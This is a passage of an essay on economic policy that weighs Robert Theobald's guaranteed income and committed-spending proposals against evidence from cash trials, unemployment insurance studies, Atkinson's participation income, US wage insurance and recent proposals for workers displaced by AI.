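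OpenResearch's results are more discouraging for Theobald. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. They didn't get better jobs on average and showed no clear increase in education overall, though younger recipients may have studied more. In Germany, recipients slept more, saw more of their friends and were more likely to take further training, while their working hours stayed about the same. Theobald would have been glad of the extra rest and time with friends, but they are not the flowering of the mind he predicted in 1964.

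Ireland tested support for creative work more directly. From 2022 it paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other creative workers, chosen by lottery from eligible applicants. They spent about four more hours a week on their creative work than applicants who were not chosen. All of them were already committed to the arts, so the trial doesn't show whether other people, such as laid-off factory workers, would take up creative work.

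### How far the results apply to Theobald's plan

None of these trials tested a 90% withdrawal rate. The closest was the Seattle–Denver trial, where some families faced a rate that started at 80% but fell as they earned more. A rate as high as 90% matters most for people deciding whether to work at all. In the OpenResearch trial, someone who gave up a $30,000 job lost $30,000. A parent of two who worked 2,000 hours a year at the 1968 minimum wage earned $3,200, but under Theobald's plan, quitting would have cost the family only $320. Hazlitt's married man would have had much less reason to keep working than almost anyone in the experiments.

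The trials were also temporary, which could bias the results in either direction. Someone who knows that the payments will end in three years may keep a job to protect their career, or may take time off while the payments last. In Seattle and Denver, families with a five-year guarantee cut their hours more than those with a three-year one, which suggests that a permanent guarantee would have a larger effect. Alaska has paid almost every resident a dividend from its oil fund since 1982, and the economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part-time. But the dividend is usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a year, which is too little to live on.

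Committed spending has an incentive problem of its own. It would start at a worker's full average pay, so if it stopped when the worker found a new job, an early return at the old salary would bring in no extra money. Studies of unemployment insurance are more useful here than the cash trials. The economists Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of available benefits lengthened the average American claimant's time out of work by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks. At that rate, extending benefits from six months to four years would add 29 to 36 weeks. This extrapolates far beyond the changes they studied, but even half that increase would have made committed spending cost several times the amount calculated from the short unemployment spells of 1968.

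Denmark is a more encouraging case. Until 2010 it paid unemployment benefits for up to four years, at up to 90% of previous wages, and its unemployment rate in 2008 was below 4%. But Denmark capped the payment, so most workers received well under 90%. It also required claimants to look for work and take part in training or job programs, a kind of supervision Theobald wanted to avoid.

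## Comparison with participation income and wage insurance

In *The Case for a Participation Income* (1996), the British economist Anthony Atkinson accepted a condition on a basic payment because he doubted that voters would support an unconditional one. Margaret Thatcher's years as prime minister had left Britain worried about dependency on benefits, and other governments also wanted social security to support their efforts to get people into jobs. The philosopher Robert Goodin considers the same political objection stronger than the economic ones: people will never agree to give others "something for nothing."

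Atkinson's participation condition was broad. *The Public Administration Case against Participation Income* (De Wispelaere and Stirton, 2007) quotes his list. Employees, the self-employed and unemployed people who are available for work qualify. So do people in approved education, training or voluntary work, and people caring for children or for elderly or disabled dependents. People who can't work because of sickness, injury or disability qualify without having to do any of these things. A healthy adult who surfs all day and does none of them gets nothing. In his 2015 book, *Inequality: What Can Be Done?*, Atkinson let people combine activities to make up a week of about 35 hours, such as 20 hours in a shop and 15 hours looking after a parent.

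Many supporters of a basic income want it to replace social insurance, the benefits that workers earn through contributions. Atkinson thought this was a mistake. He wanted to improve social insurance and use a participation income to reduce the number of people on means-tested benefits. If a means-tested benefit tops up a couple's income to £200 a week and they earn £120, they get £80, and each extra pound they earn reduces their benefit by a pound. A participation income of £40 each would bring them to £200 without the top-up, and they would keep any further earnings, apart from tax. By 2015 he was presenting the two policies as alternatives. A review of his 2015 book for BIEN, an international basic income network, lists "either a participation income or a renewal of social insurance" among his proposals.

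Theobald needed a second guarantee partly because he expected his basic minimum to replace Social Security and unemployment compensation. Atkinson left protection against particular losses to social insurance.

| | Participation income | Basic economic security | Committed spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who qualifies | Adults who contribute in an approved way, or are too sick or disabled to | Citizens and five-year residents with incomes below the guarantee | People who lose a job, with an altered version for those who quit |
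| What they must do | Work, look for work, study, care or volunteer | Nothing | Nothing |
| How the amount is set | The same for each adult, whatever their other income | The gap between income and the guarantee, plus a premium on earnings | Average pay over the last three years, shrinking for up to four years |
| Who judges | Officials who approve and check activities | Probably the tax authorities, who check incomes | Unspecified, but someone has to verify past pay |

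Participation income avoids two problems with Theobald's floor. Nobody loses 90 cents of benefit for each dollar earned, and a parent who stays home with children qualifies in their own right, so a couple has nothing to gain by separating. But a government that pays everyone, including the rich, has to raise much more in taxes.

Participation income has less in common with committed spending, which depends on past pay. Descriptions of committed spending as pay for socially useful activity are closer to Atkinson's proposal. Theobald's nearest equivalent was the student salary, which covered only study.

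### Checking unpaid activity

De Wispelaere and Stirton's main argument against participation income is that care at home is hard to verify. Officials can confirm a job from payroll records and a college course from enrollment records, but they have no reliable record of who looks after whom. They could inspect people's homes, which is intrusive, or take people at their word, which makes it easy to cheat.

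They also drafted three versions of the rule and found problems with each. The first requires at least ten hours a week of paid work, charity work, university study, or care for a parent, child or spouse. It is clear, but someone who looks after a disabled neighbor gets nothing, and people could set up colleges and sham charities to help others qualify. The second covers anyone "substantially engaged in an appropriate socially valued activity." It includes the neighbor, but it leaves caseworkers to decide what society values. The third is a detailed table of every approved activity, which few claimants or caseworkers would fully understand.

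De Wispelaere and Stirton conclude that a government has three options. It can enforce the condition weakly, which makes the payment almost an unconditional basic income. It can restrict the list to activities that are easy to check, which pushes the scheme toward workfare, where people must work or train for their benefits. Or it can pay for thorough checks and accept the burden on claimants. Supporters of basic income and supporters of workfare would choose differently, so their alliance would probably break down once somebody had to write the rules. This is a serious problem for Atkinson, because he added the condition to win political support.

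A broad condition also makes checking poor value. If 95% of adults qualify, officials have to check 20 people to exclude one.

Defenders of participation income have mostly argued that the participation condition is worth some trouble. Pérez‐Muñoz, in *Participation Income and the Provision of Socially Valuable Activities*, argues that recipients would do more to address unmet social needs than people on a basic income would do voluntarily. Heikki Hiilamo, a Finnish social policy researcher, defends it as a way to reduce poverty while recognizing many kinds of participation. Michael McGann and Mary Murphy, writing from Ireland, see it as a way to value care and environmental work that the market doesn't pay for. These are good reasons to want more unpaid work, but officials would still need a way to tell whether a particular claimant has done any.

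A better reply is that governments already pay for care without monitoring it. Britain gives parents of children under 12 credits toward a state pension through their child benefit claims. It also pays an allowance to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. Officials can check that the disabled person receives a qualifying benefit, but they largely rely on the carer's declaration for the hours. These records show that somebody needs care, but not how much the claimant gives. Such evidence may be enough for a small payment, but relying on it is close to the first of De Wispelaere and Stirton's options.

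Argentina tried something similar on a national scale during its economic crisis in 2002. Its program for unemployed heads of household paid 150 pesos a month to about two million people, who were supposed to spend at least 20 hours a week on community work, training or school. Looking after their own children at home didn't count, so the program was closer to workfare than Atkinson's proposal. Ireland's payment to artists was much easier to administer because applicants had to show that they were working artists only when they applied, and nobody counted their hours afterward. This works for artists because they can use memberships, sales and exhibitions as evidence, but people caring for a parent have no such evidence of their work.

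Theobald's absolute right to an income rules out a participation condition, because a condition has no effect unless an agency can stop the payment. Evidence from American welfare gives some support to his distrust of agencies. De Wispelaere and Stirton report that most penalties in the main cash welfare program were for missing an appointment or filling out a form incorrectly, and that some families lost their whole grant. A woman who missed an appointment because she was caring for her father could lose a participation income the same way.

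Theobald's plan would still have needed officials to check incomes, and they could have reduced a family's payment if they decided the family earned more than it reported. But income is usually better documented than unpaid care, and the officials would have had no say in how people spent their time.

The Economic Security Project, an American group that campaigns for cash payments, answers the "something for nothing" objection differently in a memo. It describes cash as "recovered wages", a partial repayment for past work that was underpaid or unpaid. Since nearly everyone who is struggling has done such work, the group proposes no new means test. This would combine Atkinson's appeal to contribution with Theobald's refusal to check for it. It is unclear whether voters would accept the argument. The memo cites a poll in which Americans preferred new jobs to direct cash, by more than three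 to one, as the response to job losses from AI.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance resembles committed spending more closely than participation income does, because both base the payment on what a worker used to earn. The United States offered a small version through Trade Adjustment Assistance, a program that ran from 1962 to 2022 for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Most participants got retraining and extended unemployment benefits. Workers aged 50 or older could choose wage insurance instead, under a pilot that began in 2002 and a permanent scheme from 2009.

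The scheme paid half the difference between the old wage and the new one:

payment = 50% × (old wage − new wage)

According to the Pennsylvania Office of Unemployment Compensation's *Reemployment Trade Adjustment Assistance 2015 (RTAA)*, payments stopped after two years, once the worker had received $10,000, or when the new job paid more than $50,000 a year, whichever came first. The worker also had to work full time, which the Wisconsin Department of Workforce Development's *Income for Older Workers* defines as at least 32 hours a week, or 20 for someone in approved training.

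Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024), in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, give the example of a worker who loses a $50,000 job and finds one that pays $40,000. The gap is $10,000, so the subsidy is $5,000 a year and the worker's total income is $45,000. After two years the worker reaches the time limit and the $10,000 cap together. If the same worker takes a worse job, the cap arrives sooner:

| New salary | Subsidy, as a yearly rate | Total income in the first year | Subsidy ends after |
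|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | Two years |
| $30,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 | One year |
| $20,000 | $15,000 | $30,000 | Eight months |

People whose wages fall the most therefore get help for the shortest time, although 85% of recipients never reached the cap. The earnings limit also creates a cliff. Someone who used to earn $70,000 would have $60,000 in the first year after taking a $50,000 job, but only $51,000 after taking a $51,000 job.

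Wage insurance uses the same formula as Friedman's negative income tax, with the worker's old wage in place of Friedman's $3,000. But it pays nothing to a worker with no earnings, while Friedman's plan would pay the most to a family with none. Under committed spending, the worker in the example would initially receive $50,000 a year without a job.

Theobald expected jobs to vanish, and wage insurance would have helped almost nobody in such an economy. But where jobs are available, wage insurance encourages people to take them, while committed spending would have encouraged them to wait. A worker who used to earn $50,000 and won't accept less than $40,000 might take a $30,000 job if wage insurance brings the income up to $40,000, at least for the first year.

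Hyman and colleagues tested whether this happens by comparing workers who lost their jobs shortly before turning 50 with workers who lost them shortly after. Both groups could get retraining and up to three years of extended unemployment benefits, but only the older group could normally choose wage insurance. The researchers followed 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms, using payroll records from 2007 to 2014. Because disability benefits also become easier to get at 50, they subtracted the change at that age among workers whose applications for trade assistance had failed.

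Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, but this advantage disappeared after four years. Eligible workers also found their first new job about three months sooner and earned over $18,000 more across the four years, not counting the subsidy. The researchers found no sign that these workers settled for lower wages or worse jobs. The extra tax revenue and the savings on unemployment benefits added up to more than the subsidies cost.

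These are impressive results for a program that paid its average recipient about $5,600. They also bear on committed spending, because the younger group's extended benefits were one of the closest things the United States had to it. Adding a subsidy for taking a job got people back to work faster than extended benefits and training alone. Committed spending would have paid more than unemployment benefits and required no training, so it would probably have kept people out of work for longer.

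The study's figures also suggest that wage insurance only partly protects a middle-class income. Workers just too young to qualify earned an average of $68,630 over the four years, or about $17,000 a year, including time without a job. Adding the $18,000 gain for eligible workers brings this to less than $22,000 a year. The gain implies that they had previously earned about $45,000 a year, so even the eligible workers lost about half of their former earnings. Committed spending would have covered much more of that loss.

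A national scheme might also work less well. Fewer than 0.3% of people filing new unemployment claims were eligible for this one, so employers had no reason to change what they offered. *Wage Insurance* (2024), the same researchers' summary for the New York Fed's Liberty Street Economics blog, warns that employers might offer lower wages if they knew many applicants would receive a subsidy. The savings would probably also be smaller if the alternative were six months of unemployment benefits rather than up to three years.

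The rules also matter. Canada tested a more generous subsidy, 75% of the gap for two years, but required people to find full-time work within 26 weeks. Few used it, and the effects were modest. Germany paid 50% in the first year and 30% in the second, but workers had to apply before starting the new job, and participation was also low. The American pilot also had a 26-week deadline, and it attracted few people before the government dropped that deadline.

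Private insurers don't offer a meaningful alternative. Hyman and colleagues suggest that the people most eager to buy wage insurance would be those who expected to lose their jobs, which would make policies expensive for everyone else. Committed spending would face the same problem, so a government would probably have to run both schemes.

Wage insurance has also had the political appeal that Theobald seems to have sought with his 1972 title, *Middle Class Support*. In *Wage insurance* (2016), the economist Robert Litan presented it as a way to help the middle class, and one that both parties might support. President Obama proposed a broader version that year, but Congress didn't enact it.

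### Proposals for workers displaced by AI

In *Resilient by Design*, the economist Ioana Marinescu (2025) proposes a pair of programs much like Theobald's. The first, AI Adjustment Insurance, would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The second, the Digital Dividend, would pay everyone a small cash sum funded by a tax on the digital sector.

Marinescu plans for several possible futures, whereas Theobald designed his guarantees for one he was sure would come. If AI causes only a temporary rise in unemployment, most of the support would come from the insurance. If jobs become scarce across the economy and stay scarce, the government could raise the dividend until it became a real income guarantee. This handles an uncertain forecast better than Theobald's approach does, but the dividend starts small, so people whose insurance ran out before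 the government raised the dividend would have much less to live on than Theobald's floor would have given them.

According to the podcast page *Ioana Marinescu on insuring workers*, the insurance is modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which had trouble deciding who qualified. Investigators had to determine whether imports had caused each layoff, and they approved about 61% of petitions. A worker replaced by a computer didn't qualify unless trade was also involved. Insurance against AI displacement would instead require determining whether AI had caused the layoff, which would be no easier. Suppose an accounting firm buys software that lets each accountant do twice as much, loses a large client, and then lays off ten people. It would be hard to decide how many of them AI had displaced. Committed spending avoids this question because it would pay people who lost their jobs for any reason.

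OpenAI proposed something similar in April 2026. According to Gadget Review's *OpenAI's Plan to Save Your Job*, wage insurance and cash payments would start automatically once job losses from AI passed set thresholds, and continue until the labor market recovered. A national threshold could use overall estimates, so no one would have to rule on whether AI caused each layoff, but it would not help workers who lost their jobs before the country reached it.

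Congress has concentrated on other measures. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* counts six bills on the subject between March 2025 and March 2026, mainly to collect better data and support training. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI, which is a problem for any insurance that depends on that attribution.

### Theobald's influence

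Cogan and Heil, writing for the Hoover Institution, list Theobald with Thomas Paine, Milton Friedman and James Tobin among the thinkers who developed the case for a universal basic income.

His second guarantee has no similar line of descent. De Wispelaere and Stirton credit participation income to Atkinson, who came to it because he was dissatisfied with means-tested benefits in Britain. The earliest wage insurance proposal that Hyman and colleagues found dates from 1984, sixteen years after *Committed Spending*. Marinescu's two programs resemble Theobald's two guarantees, but this isn't evidence of influence, since anyone worried about both poverty and sudden job loss could arrive at an income floor plus insurance.
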